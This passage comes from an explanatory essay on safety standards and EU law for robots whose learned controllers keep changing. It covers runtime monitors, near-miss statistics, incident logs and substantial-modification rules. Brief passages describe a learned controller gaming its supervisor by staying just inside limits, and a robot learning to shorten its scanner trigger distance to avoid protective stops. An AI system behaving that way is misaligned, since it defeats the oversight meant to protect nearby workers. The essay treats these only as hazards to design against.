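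The extension project, P7009.1, is more relevant to the warehouse alarm because it concerns systems already in operation. According to IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, it will define capabilities that help people intervene when a system behaves anomalously. These are to form part of a safety management system, an organisation's standing arrangements for controlling risk. The search terms for its literature include "near miss", "close call" and learning from incidents, though Wallace says that list is still being developed. IEEE authorised the project in November 2024, so the working group has until about the end of 2028 under the four-year rule. Farrell and colleagues still listed it as forthcoming in June 2026.

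### The measures in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives more detailed advice. It is a technical report, so it offers information and options instead of requirements. Its introduction warns that continuously improving a model undermines verification, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. The report also advises designers to build a system that can tolerate a failure safely, as well as improving the quality of the AI.

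The table applies its main measures to the warehouse robot. The last column adds a weakness that matters when the controller keeps learning.

| Measure | In the warehouse robot | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input monitor | Flags images unlike the training data | Each retraining changes the data to compare with |
| Output monitor | Flags a proposed speed outside the known range | Misses harmful actions within the range |
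| Back-up controller or power-off | Fixed software parks the robot, or the brakes clamp | The back-up runs so rarely that nobody notices it no longer suits the site |
| Supervision within safe limits | Caps speed according to distance | Training can push the controller towards the edge of the limits |
| Redundancy | Three steering networks vote | Networks trained on the same recordings can share an error |
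| Incident feedback | Each incident becomes a new test scenario | Fails if nobody records near misses |

Limits can also be too strict. TR 5469 cautions that simple bounds may inhibit a learned component so much that it merely mimics the limiter. If the warehouse robot could never exceed 0.3 m/s, teaching it to steer would achieve little. The report suggests instead using bounds that account for how the machine moves, as the stopping-distance condition does. Even these tend to be conservative, and they do not bring a machine back towards safer conditions, so the report suggests using them to trigger a stabilising back-up controller.

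Voting works well only when the networks make different mistakes. If each of three networks is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong at once about 0.03% of the time. If all three learned from recordings in which cutting corners saved time, they may all vote to cut the corner. TR 5469 therefore recommends diversity, such as separate development teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware, but this is expensive to maintain every week.

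TR 5469 suggests using a system's own incident statistics as continuing evidence of its safety and adding reported incidents to the test scenarios. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a proposal for cars, goes further and uses logged violations to refine either the AI model or its safety specification. Both kinds of refinement need care in a learning robot. If training only penalises the supervisor's interventions, the easiest behaviour for the controller to learn is to stay just inside the limit. A manager under pressure to improve throughput may also relax the specification in the name of refining it.

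### The planned successor and industrial robot safety

ISO and IEC plan to follow the report with a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can contain requirements. It was still a committee draft when Jelizaveta Konstantinova wrote about it in 2026 for the Institution of Engineering and Technology, so its wording could change. Konstantinova describes a session on the draft at that year's European Robotics Forum in Stavanger. The draft's approach covers fault analysis, mitigation, testing, statistical assessment of performance, and monitoring. It treats drift in the data as a possible source of faults, alongside gaps in the data, weaknesses in the model and interactions with the surroundings, so a robot could count as faulty even if nothing in it had broken.

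The draft's "AI monitor" detects declining performance in real time, and separate supervisory mechanisms let people oversee the system. The monitor is a useful addition, but it would catch tighter cornering only if the maker counted separation distance as part of performance.

Konstantinova also leaves unclear whether the monitor would use AI. TR 5469 permits monitors with or without AI, but asks designers of AI monitors to consider how independent the monitor is from the system it watches. If the maker retrained both on the same fleet recordings, the monitor might learn that tight cornering is normal.

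ISO 10218-1:2025 sets safety requirements for the design of industrial robots. Konstantinova summarises its principles as predictable behaviour, inherently safe design and systematic risk reduction, and argues that AI standards should extend this framework to cover the uncertainty that learned components add. This is compatible with TR 5469, under which the required level of safety is the same whether or not a system uses AI, and existing functional safety standards still cover the conventional software.

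That gives a maker another reason to keep learned software out of safety functions, since engineers can assess a fixed speed cap, a spring-applied brake and a scanner with established methods. The law also restricts what a robot's learned settings may change. Konstantinova reports that a recurring point in another session at the forum was that safety has to shape the design from the start, because later changes to the architecture can require a major redesign. For instance, if the learned controller sends its commands straight to the motors, there is nowhere to insert a supervisor.

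### A humanoid that needs power to stand

Cutting the power is a poor fallback for a two-legged robot, whose stability the IEEE humanoid study group called the critical bottleneck. TR 5469 states that in any machine with inertia or instability, the monitor must raise the alarm early enough for the back-up controller to reach a safe state without breaching a limit on the way.

A simplified model of balance shows how little time that can leave. Treat the robot as a weight at height *h* above its ankle, with the weight a distance *x* ahead of the ankle and moving forwards at speed *v*. Engineers combine the two:

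ξ = x + v / √(g/h)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The robot can recover by pressing down with the front of its foot while ξ lies behind its toes, but it has to take a step once ξ passes them. If the ankle does nothing, ξ grows in proportion to e^(t√(g/h)), or about fivefold in half a second for a weight 0.9 m up. A robot that starts at rest, leaning 2 cm forwards, with its toes 10 cm ahead of its ankle, would therefore need to step after about half a second.

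A supervisor can handle this case if it switches early enough to a back-up controller that steadies the robot and then lowers it into a crouching or sitting position. Hobbs and colleagues list two-legged walking among the existing uses of runtime assurance. Farrell and colleagues describe a similar solution for a mine-inspection drone, which also cannot simply switch off. If the drone loses its signal, it retraces its path and lands.

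The humanoid's back-up is more complex because it needs working motors, joint sensors, a computer and a power supply. It therefore depends on fault tolerance, whereas the warehouse robot can rely on a spring. The humanoid's maker also has to verify the balance controller for different loads and floors. If a knee motor seizes in mid-stride, software may be unable to prevent the fall. The remaining protection is to keep people out of the area where the robot could land, which is difficult if the robot's job is to help somebody out of a chair.

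A humanoid has more time to respond when the alarm is for slow drift. It can finish its step, put down what it is carrying and sit before anyone changes the software.

### More near misses inside every limit

Suppose an update makes the warehouse robot pass people at a distance of 50 to 60 cm more often. It still keeps to the 50 cm minimum and the speed cap, and it can always stop in time. The supervisor checks each action and allows it because no limit is broken. The monitor that Farrell and colleagues describe in a simulated warehouse would also miss the change, because it checks the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator against fixed constraints.

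A limit on individual actions cannot control how often the robot comes close to that limit. Raising the minimum passing distance to 60 cm would remove these near misses, but the next update could produce more passes at 61 cm, and the robot might not be able to pass anyone in a narrow aisle.

The maker can detect the change sooner by counting near misses across many robots than by counting them for one. If each robot meets people 200 times a day and near misses rise from two to three per thousand encounters, one robot's 30-day total rises from about 12 to 18. Chance alone would typically move the total of 12 by three or four, so the increase is suggestive but not conclusive. Across 200 robots, the daily total rises from 80 to 120, while chance would typically move the total of 80 by only about nine. If the encounters are reasonably independent, the maker could see the change within a day or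 two and withdraw the update.

This works only if the robots record passes that broke no rule. A maker that logs only collisions, protective stops and the supervisor's corrections would have nothing to count. Because the maker cannot point to any single pass as a violation, it depends entirely on the tolerance it fixed in advance.

A local cause, such as a new shelf layout, takes longer to detect. At a site with ten robots, near misses would rise from four to six a day, and the excess would take about nine days to reach three times the typical chance variation.

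## Records that let others reconstruct what a robot did

A maker can see from a rise in near misses that its robots have changed, but not why. To explain a near miss, an investigator needs to know which software the robot was running, what it sensed and what it decided. Traceability is the ability to link an event to the software version, data, settings and decisions behind it. If a robot's controller is frozen, the investigator can fill some gaps in the record by testing the robot again. The warehouse robot may have had three new controllers by then, so testing it again may not show how it behaved at the time of the near miss.

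### One near miss

Suppose that on a Tuesday afternoon the robot rounds a blind corner and passes a picker at 54 cm, where the accepted version kept about 80 cm. Nobody gets hurt, the robot breaks no limit and the scanner does not stop it. The picker complains the following week. A useful record would contain something like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for this near miss |
|---|---|
| Robot, place and time | Robot 112, aisle 9, 14:07:32, with the known error of its clock |
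| Software versions | Steering 41, grasping 41, supervisor 3, scanner 2 |
| Settings and stored memories | Speed cap at corners 1.5 m/s, unchanged since March |
| Training data | A list of the recordings behind steering 41 |
| What the robot sensed | Scanner distances and camera images for ten seconds either side |
| What it decided | Steering chose a path 20 cm from the shelf end; the supervisor changed nothing |
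| What it did | Wheel speeds and a closest approach of 54 cm |
| Interventions | A technician refitted the scanner on Monday |

An engineer first checks the refitted scanner, because a crooked one could give a false distance. The camera images show the picker in the same place, so the 54 cm is correct. The engineer then loads the accepted steering component into a simulator, starts it from the recorded scene and finds that the robot passes the picker at 81 cm. The corner and the picker are the same in both runs, so the software caused the difference.

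The engineer repeats the run with each stored version and finds that the distance dropped at version 39. The training list for that version includes a batch of recordings from a site in Łódź with very wide aisles, where tight cornering did no harm. The maker can retrain without that batch and see whether the distance recovers.

If the maker had thrown away the old weights, the inquiry would have established only that version 41 was responsible. For a shared controller with seven billion two-byte weights, each version takes 14 GB and a year of weekly versions about 730 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk. If each robot adapts its own weights, though, daily full copies from 200 robots would take about a petabyte a year, so the maker would have to store only the changes. It would also have to save any memories the robots keep, as Robo-COP does.

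### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021, the *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, sets requirements to meet. IEEE SA published it in March 2022 and offers it for free. According to IEEE's scope statement, it covers systems that use machine learning and the data sets that train them. The standard's general principle is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. It does not advise designers on how to achieve that.

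The standard distinguishes five groups of people who need information: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the scale that the working group drafted for each, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. An assessor checks whether the robot demonstrably has the property a level requires. Level 1 requires what a well-designed robot of the time would already have had, while some higher levels require techniques that were still being researched. The scale for users, for instance, starts with a manual and rises to a robot that can answer "what would you do if…?" questions.

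The investigators' levels are cumulative. The table follows Winfield and colleagues' abridged version for robots, so the published standard may be worded differently.

| Level | What investigators should get | What they would learn about the near miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings that they can play back | The robot cut the corner |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | Its speed and the 54 cm distance |
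| 3 | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, plus high-level decisions | It chose the close path |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Why it chose that path |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | How the whole manoeuvre unfolded |

Level 4 is the hardest for a learned controller to meet. A neural network uses millions of multiplications to turn an image into a path, and those calculations may not contain a reason that can be recorded. A designer could also train the network to produce a written explanation, but it might not match the calculation that controlled the wheels.

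None of these levels mentions the software version, the settings or the training data. A robot could therefore reach level 5 even if investigators couldn't tell which week's controller was running. The certifiers' scale covers where training data came from, but an investigator may never see the certifier's file. The maker of a learning robot should add all three to the log, even if the standard doesn't require them.

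Readers also learn very little from a bare claim of compliance, since a system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues call such a claim misleading and want makers to state the level for each group. In one of their examples, a fictional firm designing a hospital vacuum cleaner settles for level 3 for investigators, partly because the robot will not learn. By that reasoning, the warehouse robot should meet a higher level because it does learn.

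### The ethical black box

In 2021 no logging standard existed for robots in general, which made level 3 hard to reach. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed an "ethical black box" in 2017, modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes an early version that would store the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning so that an investigator could find out exactly why it made a wrong decision. This design suits a robot that reasons in explicit steps better than one that runs a neural network. Winfield also chaired the working group for IEEE 7001, so the standard's support for recorders is not an independent endorsement of his proposal.

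*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard and invited comments. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves. One record describes the robot and names a responsible person, and another gives the number and dates of the stored entries. The rest hold operating data, such as motor commands and actual positions, sensor values, camera frames, users' commands, and a code for each decision with an optional reason. The suggested recording interval is two seconds for motors and short-range sensors and ten seconds for cameras. Once storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

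This design would need changes to suit the warehouse robot. At 1.5 m/s, the robot travels three metres between two-second entries, so a whole near miss could happen between them. Twenty entries a second would reduce that distance to 7.5 cm. The draft also allows only one record describing the robot. The version number in that record is optional, and in the draft's example it refers to the robot model. After an update, a reader of the log couldn't tell which version of the controller produced last month's data unless the maker had put the software version into one of the spare fields in each entry.

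The draft also leaves records open to tampering. It gives each record a non-cryptographic checksum, a number calculated from the contents. This reveals accidental damage, but anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum to match. These problems can all be fixed, and the draft was only a first version for discussion.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested such a recorder in a staged accident, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. In February 2024, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, a volunteer wearing a powered exoskeleton played a warehouse worker who scuffles with a co-worker, ignores his manager's advice to take a break, and carries on lifting alone until a box falls on his face. The recorder stored 12 values a second, covering the muscle sensors, the resulting commands, and the position, torque and temperature of each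 elbow. Two volunteer investigators, who knew only what type of robot was involved, interviewed the participants and then examined the log.

The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, as the organisers had planned, because every value in the log fell to zero at the time of Paul's accident. They could not establish whether Paul had pushed his co-worker earlier. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but they had little confidence in that clue because an unplanned fault had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log.

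Winfield and colleagues call the zeros in the log unambiguous evidence of a power loss. That is slightly too strong, because the debriefing revealed that a broken recorder could also produce them. They recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. The investigators struggled to interpret the data and wanted a tool to plot or replay it, which supports IEEE's level 5. They also thought they should have read the log before the interviews, but warned that logs can be persuasive even though they record only part of what happened.

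The trial staged one accident, with a cause chosen in advance and no software update. Outsiders could evidently use the recorder to find a sudden power failure, but the trial did not test whether they could trace a gradual change in learned behaviour, which would be much harder.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires some record-keeping. Under section 1.1.9 of its Annex III, a machine must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and must be able to provide that information at all times in an easily accessible form. It must also collect evidence of any change to the installed software or its configuration, and of any intervention in the software, whether legitimate, such as an update from the manufacturer, or illegitimate, such as a hack. The section does not specify how long the evidence must be kept.

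Section 1.2.1 requires the control system to enable a tracing log of data about interventions, and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour that can work with varying levels of autonomy must also record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and this data must remain available for one year after collection.

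These records would only partly explain the near miss in aisle 9. The supervisor and the scanner contain safety software, so the five-year log would list any new versions of that software, though there may be none. Steering 41 changes every week but is not obviously safety software. Its version would appear in the log only if a routine update counts as an "intervention", which it arguably does. The one-year data would show that the scanner detected the picker and that nothing required it to stop the robot, but not why the steering component selected the close path. A maker that records only this minimum could prove that its safety system worked but could not explain why the robot had come to depend on it more.

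On-robot adaptation fits the wording even less well. The five years run from an upload, and a robot that retrains itself uploads nothing.

### How the AI Act's logs compare

In the text adopted in 2024, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider, usually the maker, must keep any logs under its control. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation using the system.

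| Rule | What it covers | Minimum period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, 1.1.9 | Installed software; evidence of interventions and changes | None stated | Protection against corruption |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.2.1 | Intervention data and uploaded versions of safety software | Five years after upload | Showing conformity to an authority |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.2.1, self-evolving machines | Decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection | Showing conformity to an authority |
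| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic event logs | Capability for the system's lifetime | Finding risks and substantial modifications; monitoring in use |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Logs under the provider's control | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise | As Article 12 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Logs under the deployer's control | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise | As Article 12 |

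The AI Act sets a shorter minimum retention period than the Machinery Regulation, but its logs have a broader purpose. The Machinery Regulation requires evidence that a machine conforms, while logs under Article 12 of the AI Act are meant to help people notice that a system has become risky or changed substantially, which is close to looking for drift.

For machinery, the European Union's July 2026 amendments leave logging to requirements that the European Commission must add to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect several articles of the AI Act, including Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26. The omission could matter if the robot stores its logs on a server in the customer's warehouse, because the new rules might then require the maker to keep logs it does not control, without requiring the customer to keep them. Annex III covers the design and construction of machines,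 so it would be an awkward place to put obligations on customers anyway.

If the warehouse robot identified pickers remotely by their faces, Article 12 would still apply directly. The robot's logs would have to record when each use started and ended, the database it searched, the images that produced a match and the people who checked the result. A European standard on logging, meant to supply the technical detail, is still in draft.

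### Logs reserved for the authorities

For both periods in section 1.2.1, the log exists "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine, after a reasoned request from a competent national authority. Read strictly, that bars the maker from using the one-year safety data to look for drift, and an injured picker from using it at all.

On a milder reading, the words limit only what the law can demand. The maker must log enough to demonstrate conformity but may keep other records, or even the same data, for other purposes. This reading seems more likely, since there is little reason for a safety law to forbid makers to learn from safety data. The provision does not apply until January 2027, so no court has had to choose between the readings. A cautious maker can keep a separate operating log with its own stated purposes.

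Neither reading gives investigators, workers or injured people a right to see anything. Section 1.1.9 has no such restriction, so a picker may be able to read the installed software version off the robot, but the software will usually have been updated by the time they look. Authorities have other powers, and courts can order disclosure in liability cases, but only after something has gone wrong.

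Accident investigators have the strongest claim to fuller records. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, imagine an elderly woman who collapses at home while her care robot fails to call for help. Her family would depend entirely on the maker's goodwill to find out why, and the maker might not have the tools to investigate. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) found that no accident investigation agency was responsible for robots in private homes. Makers of driverless cars often shared recorder data voluntarily, but the data showed only what had gone wrong and not why, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

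The University of York's *Provision for investigation of incidents and accidents* says that investigators often need both the data and the ability to interpret it, but leaves its practical guidance "to be determined".

Workers also have reason to want access to the records, because they could use them to show that a robot's behaviour has changed. Pickers may sense that a robot has begun to crowd them months before anyone at the maker checks the data, and a graph of passing distances would let them prove it. An injured picker needs much the same information to establish what caused the injury. Without it, only the maker can tell whether the robot had changed.

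The main objection to these records is privacy. A log of how close the robot came to people also records where those people were, and a warehouse manager could use it to find out who takes long breaks. Detailed logs can also help an attacker. Makers have trade secrets to protect too, and a competitor might learn a good deal from the training list for version 39. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) accept that explanations of a system's decisions have to respect intellectual property in sensitive algorithms.

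Cost is a weaker objection than it looks, because storing versions is cheap, as the figures above show. Most of the expense is the time people spend answering requests and removing personal details.

These objections justify restricting access to raw logs, but not withholding everything. Pickers' representatives could receive monthly distances for each corner, without names, video or weights. An injured person needs only the log entries around one event. An independent investigator needs the old controllers and the scene, but could run them on the maker's premises without taking a copy.

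It is harder to decide whether these records should be used to assign blame. Winfield and colleagues point out that aviation keeps safety investigations separate from inquiries into fault, and restricts the use of safety evidence for punishment or legal claims, so that people will speak openly. A robot maker might likewise share more data if nobody could use it to sue. But that would deny an injured warehouse picker the evidence most likely to prove their case. Aviation's approach works partly because public investigators with their own legal powers examine air accidents, and there is no equivalent for accidents involving warehouse robots.

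### Drift that outlasts its evidence

Suppose the robot passes people 4 cm closer every year. After three years it passes them at 68 cm instead of 80, a change of 12 cm that exceeds the 5 cm tolerance. If the maker keeps detailed data for only one year, the records show a change from about 72 cm to 68. That is within the tolerance, so the data alone would not show that the robot has drifted too far.

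More generally, a steady drift of *r* centimetres a year moves the robot by *r* × *W* within a record that covers *W* years. The record shows a change larger than the tolerance ε only if:

r > ε / W

With a tolerance of five centimetres, and assuming that each log includes passing distances, the thresholds are:

| Record | Length | Slowest steady drift it can reveal by itself |
|---|---|---|
| A recorder that overwrites itself after eight weeks | 8 weeks | About 33 cm a year |
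| AI Act logs kept for the minimum period | 6 months | 10 cm a year |
| Safety decision data under the Machinery Regulation | 1 year | 5 cm a year |

A recorder that overwrites its oldest entries can realistically keep eight weeks of data. Saving one 300 kB camera frame every ten seconds produces about 1.7 GB in a 16-hour day, which would fill 100 GB in roughly that time.

A sudden change can also disappear from the records. If an update brought the robot 10 cm closer to people fourteen months ago, the retained year of data shows no change. The five-year log might still contain the update's date, but a version number won't help an investigator if nobody kept the weights or distances from before the update. That log also covers only software uploaded after sale, so it omits the accepted version. The maker has to keep the technical documentation for ten years, but this describes the product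 as sold, not how it behaved in this warehouse.

Drift shows up in summaries, so the maker doesn't need to keep every camera image for the life of the robot, which would be expensive and intrusive. If the maker stored one daily average for each of six signals in ten kinds of situation, at eight bytes each, 200 robots would produce about half a gigabyte in fifteen years. Together with the baseline and the accepted controller, those averages would show how far a robot's behaviour had drifted and when. They would reveal much less about individual pickers than video does, except perhaps at a site with only one or two of them.

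Nobody can reconstruct a particular near miss from averages, so the maker also needs a way to save detailed entries before the recorder overwrites them. The robot could save them automatically whenever it passes less than 60 cm from someone, without waiting for a complaint, because the picker in aisle 9 took a week to complain and another might take three months.

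## When learning counts as a change to the product

Fifteen years of daily averages could prove that a robot now passes people 12 cm closer than it used to, but not whether it is still legally the product its maker assessed. Before a robot goes on sale, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires its maker to describe it in technical documentation, check it against the safety requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE marking. If the robot later learns to behave in ways the documentation does not cover, someone may have to repeat the assessment.

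The rules are fairly simple for robots still in the factory. A maker that produces a series must have procedures to keep every unit in conformity, and must take account of changes to the design. If a robot ships in June with version 41 of the steering component, the documentation must cover version 41. The rules are harder to apply to robots already working in a customer's aisles.

### What makes a modification substantial

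The Regulation calls a change that requires a new assessment a substantial modification. The change must meet all of these conditions:

- It alters the machine, by physical or digital means, after sale or first use.
- The maker did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

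The last condition excludes many changes. Suppose an unplanned update raises the warehouse robot's cornering speed from 1.5 to 1.8 m/s. To stop the robot 50 cm short of a person, its scanner must now trigger at 2.12 m instead of 1.7 m. An engineer could widen the existing scanner's field, which changes the safety control system, or cap the speed, but neither fix adds a device. The robot would clearly meet the condition if it needed a second scanner wired into its safety controls, or if it had learned to lift crates so high that it needed ballast to keep from tipping over.

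On a literal reading, a robot can therefore become much more dangerous without being substantially modified, provided that software can make it safe again. The Regulation's explanatory recitals use a looser phrase, "new significant protective measures", which could include a major software safeguard. But recitals only help to interpret the articles, and the article's wording is more specific.

Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment and declaration. In a linked group of machines, they need not repeat tests on machines the modification doesn't affect. Repairs that don't affect compliance don't count as substantial modifications, so a technician can replace a worn gripper pad without becoming a manufacturer. Private owners who modify a robot for their own use are also exempt, even if they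 retrain a humanoid that works near children.

### Three changes to the warehouse robot

| Condition | Weekly update the maker planned before sale | Tighter cornering nobody predicted | Customer retrains the steering on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the machine after sale | Yes | Yes if an update caused it; no if the shelves moved | Yes |
| Not foreseen or planned by the maker | No | Disputable | Yes, unless the maker provided for it |
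| New hazard or higher risk | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| Further protection of the listed kinds needed | Makes no difference | Only if a speed cap or rollback is not enough | Depends on the result |
| Substantial modification? | No | Usually not | Only if the change meets every condition |

A planned weekly update does not meet the definition, even if one version turns out to be more dangerous than the last. The maker must still correct, withdraw or recall the robot if the new version puts it in breach of the safety requirements. The definition determines only whether somebody has to assess the robot as if it were new.

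However, the definition does not specify when the maker must have foreseen the change. A maker always plans its own updates before releasing them, so on the loosest reading none of them could ever qualify. The recitals point to a stricter reading, because they refer to software updates foreseen when the machine goes on the market or into service.

Unpredicted drift also makes it hard to decide how general the maker's forecast may be. The maker foresaw that the steering would change but not that the robot would start to crowd people at corners. Learning could never amount to a substantial modification if it were enough to write "the controller will learn", but almost every update might count as one if the maker had to predict each movement.

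A workable compromise would be to test whether the robot is still within its validated limits. A robot has arguably evolved as foreseen if it still keeps 50 cm away from people and stays under 1.5 m/s, but not if it breaks either limit. Even within the limits, it may leave the pickers less margin than they relied on. The Regulation does not state this test, but a maker could write the limits down before sale and an inspector could check them.

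On-robot adaptation fits the definition badly, because the duties fall on the person who "carries out" the modification. If a robot learns to corner differently in a customer's warehouse, it does so using the maker's learning software and its experience there, but nobody decided to make that change.

A customer that retrains the steering without the maker's agreement is plainly making a change the maker did not foresee. If the retrained robot needs a second scanner, the customer has to do a manufacturer's work, and few warehouse firms have the staff or test data to do it. The maker could avoid this by supplying a retraining tool with stated limits, since retraining within those limits would be foreseen.

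Importers and distributors face a lower threshold. They take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product already on the market in a way that means its compliance "might be affected", even if it needs no new protection. A dealer who retrains robots as a service could therefore take on duties that a customer making the same change would not.

### Hazards the maker has to foresee

Foreseen changes are not reassessed, so the risk assessment before sale is especially important. For a machine designed to work with varying levels of autonomy, the assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at that point as an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. For the steering component, the maker might consider higher speeds, closer passes and new routes, decide how far each could go, and test the robot at those extremes as well as in its original state.

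The word "intended" is hard to apply here, because the maker intends the robot to become quicker but the closer passes are a side effect. However, the maker also has a general duty to identify hazards, and protective measures must aim to eliminate risk throughout the machine's foreseeable lifetime. The maker would therefore be unwise to leave tight cornering out of the assessment just because it was unintended.

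Section 1.2.1 of the Regulation's Annex III also restricts learning. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and the control system must not permit changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes that the machine generates while learning. Suppose a robot learned to reduce the time lost to protective stops by shortening its scanner's trigger distance from 1.7 to 1.2 m. At 1.5 m/s it needs 1.2 m to stop, so it would reach the person just as it stopped. A design that allowed this change would break the rule whether or not the change was a substantial modification. The obvious way to comply is to prevent the learned software from changing the scanner's settings, as the warehouse robot's maker does.

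### Changes determined in advance

The AI Act separately defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A change can meet this definition even if it creates no need for new guards. If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, at the initial assessment. *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes this exemption.

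This exemption does not cover the warehouse robot, because the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Union has told the Commission to reflect certain articles of the Act in new machinery requirements, but Article 43 is not one of them. At least until those requirements are written, the robot's maker has to rely on the less precise words "foreseen or planned" in the Machinery Regulation.

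A surgical robot remains under the AI Act if its AI is high-risk. Such a robot might have a learned component that sets stitch tension, and its maker might want to retrain that component every three months on recordings from hospitals. Before sale, the maker could specify that tension will stay within a fixed range, that each version must place 300 stitches in artificial tissue without a tear, and that hospitals will return to the previous version if tears become more common. Retraining within that plan would come under Article 43(4), but teaching the robot to cut tissue would not.

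However, the EU's medical devices Regulation applies at the same time. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that it has no equivalent exemption for learning devices and requires makers to inform their notified body, the outside organisation that assesses the device, of changes. The firm also questions whether the AI Act's relief extends to medical devices at all. A maker's quarterly update could therefore need no new assessment under the AI Act but still have to go to the notified body under the medical devices Regulation.

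In the United States, makers can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of such a plan: specific modifications to the model, methods for validating each one, and protocols for reverting updates that make performance worse. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each. The stitching plan above has all three parts, so it could form the core of an American application. This approach suits a learning robot better than the Machinery Regulation's, because the regulator sees which changes are planned and which are not before the first update, and does not have to work this out after an accident.

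Surgical robot models put on the market before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in August 2028 are exempt from those duties until their design changes significantly. New units of the same model are also exempt as long as the design stays unchanged. The July 2026 amendments do not specify whether retraining counts as a design change. A maker would probably argue that new weights in the same network do not change the design. That argument serves the maker's interests, but it is not unreasonable.

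In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) examine software agents, which plan tasks and use tools such as e-mail and databases with little human involvement. They treat drift as a question about the same boundary, placing it between adaptive behaviour that the provider anticipated and substantial modification. They conclude that high-risk agents whose drift is untraceable cannot currently satisfy the AI Act. The reasoning seems to apply to a surgical robot too, since a maker that cannot trace how the stitching changed cannot show that the change stayed within the plan. This is a reason to keep version logs and a stored baseline, but it does not rule out learning that a maker can trace.

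Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, before the amendments, and worked partly from draft standards. They found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on changes in a system's behaviour while it runs.

### Does a frozen model have self-evolving behaviour?

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess a safety component if it performs a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The same applies to such systems when a maker builds them into a machine. But the Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. The term could be read narrowly, as behaviour that can keep changing through learning after sale, or broadly, as any behaviour that came from training, even if the weights never change again.

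Osborne Clarke's *MVO und Product Compliance* (2026), a law firm's slide deck, takes the narrow view and excludes systems that are already fully trained (*austrainiert*). *Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026), from the Austrian trade association Metalltechnische Industrie, does the same. It relies on recital 55, which excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions".

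Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for the broad reading, that the Regulation is concerned with a system's ability to adapt, whenever the learning took place. On this view, a frozen neural network that monitors a factory for anomalies counts, because its response to unfamiliar patterns comes from training. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* acknowledges that no official definition exists and adopts a working definition, which includes software that uses machine learning and operates on generalisations from data, whether training happens before or during use.

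Both organisations sell services to companies that need such assessments. Intertek's article appears beside advertisements for its machinery and AI assurance programmes, and the Danish institute gives its definition on the page where it offers the examinations. This is a reason to look for support elsewhere, though both may be right. Intertek attributes its reading to unnamed "expert interpretations". The trade association has the opposite interest, since its members would pay for the examinations.

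The wording favours the narrow reading. If every trained model counted as "self-evolving", the term would add almost nothing to "using machine learning approaches". Intertek describes a frozen network's responses as "a form of evolved behaviour", but "evolving" means that the behaviour is still changing. The rule on risk assessment also refers to evolution during the machine's lifecycle.

The rule's purpose better supports the broad reading. Recital 54 justifies outside assessment by data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen network can have all four. Recital 55 is also less decisive than the Austrian slides suggest. It describes software that both cannot learn and was programmed only to execute certain automated functions, and arguably nobody programmed a neural network's responses in that sense.

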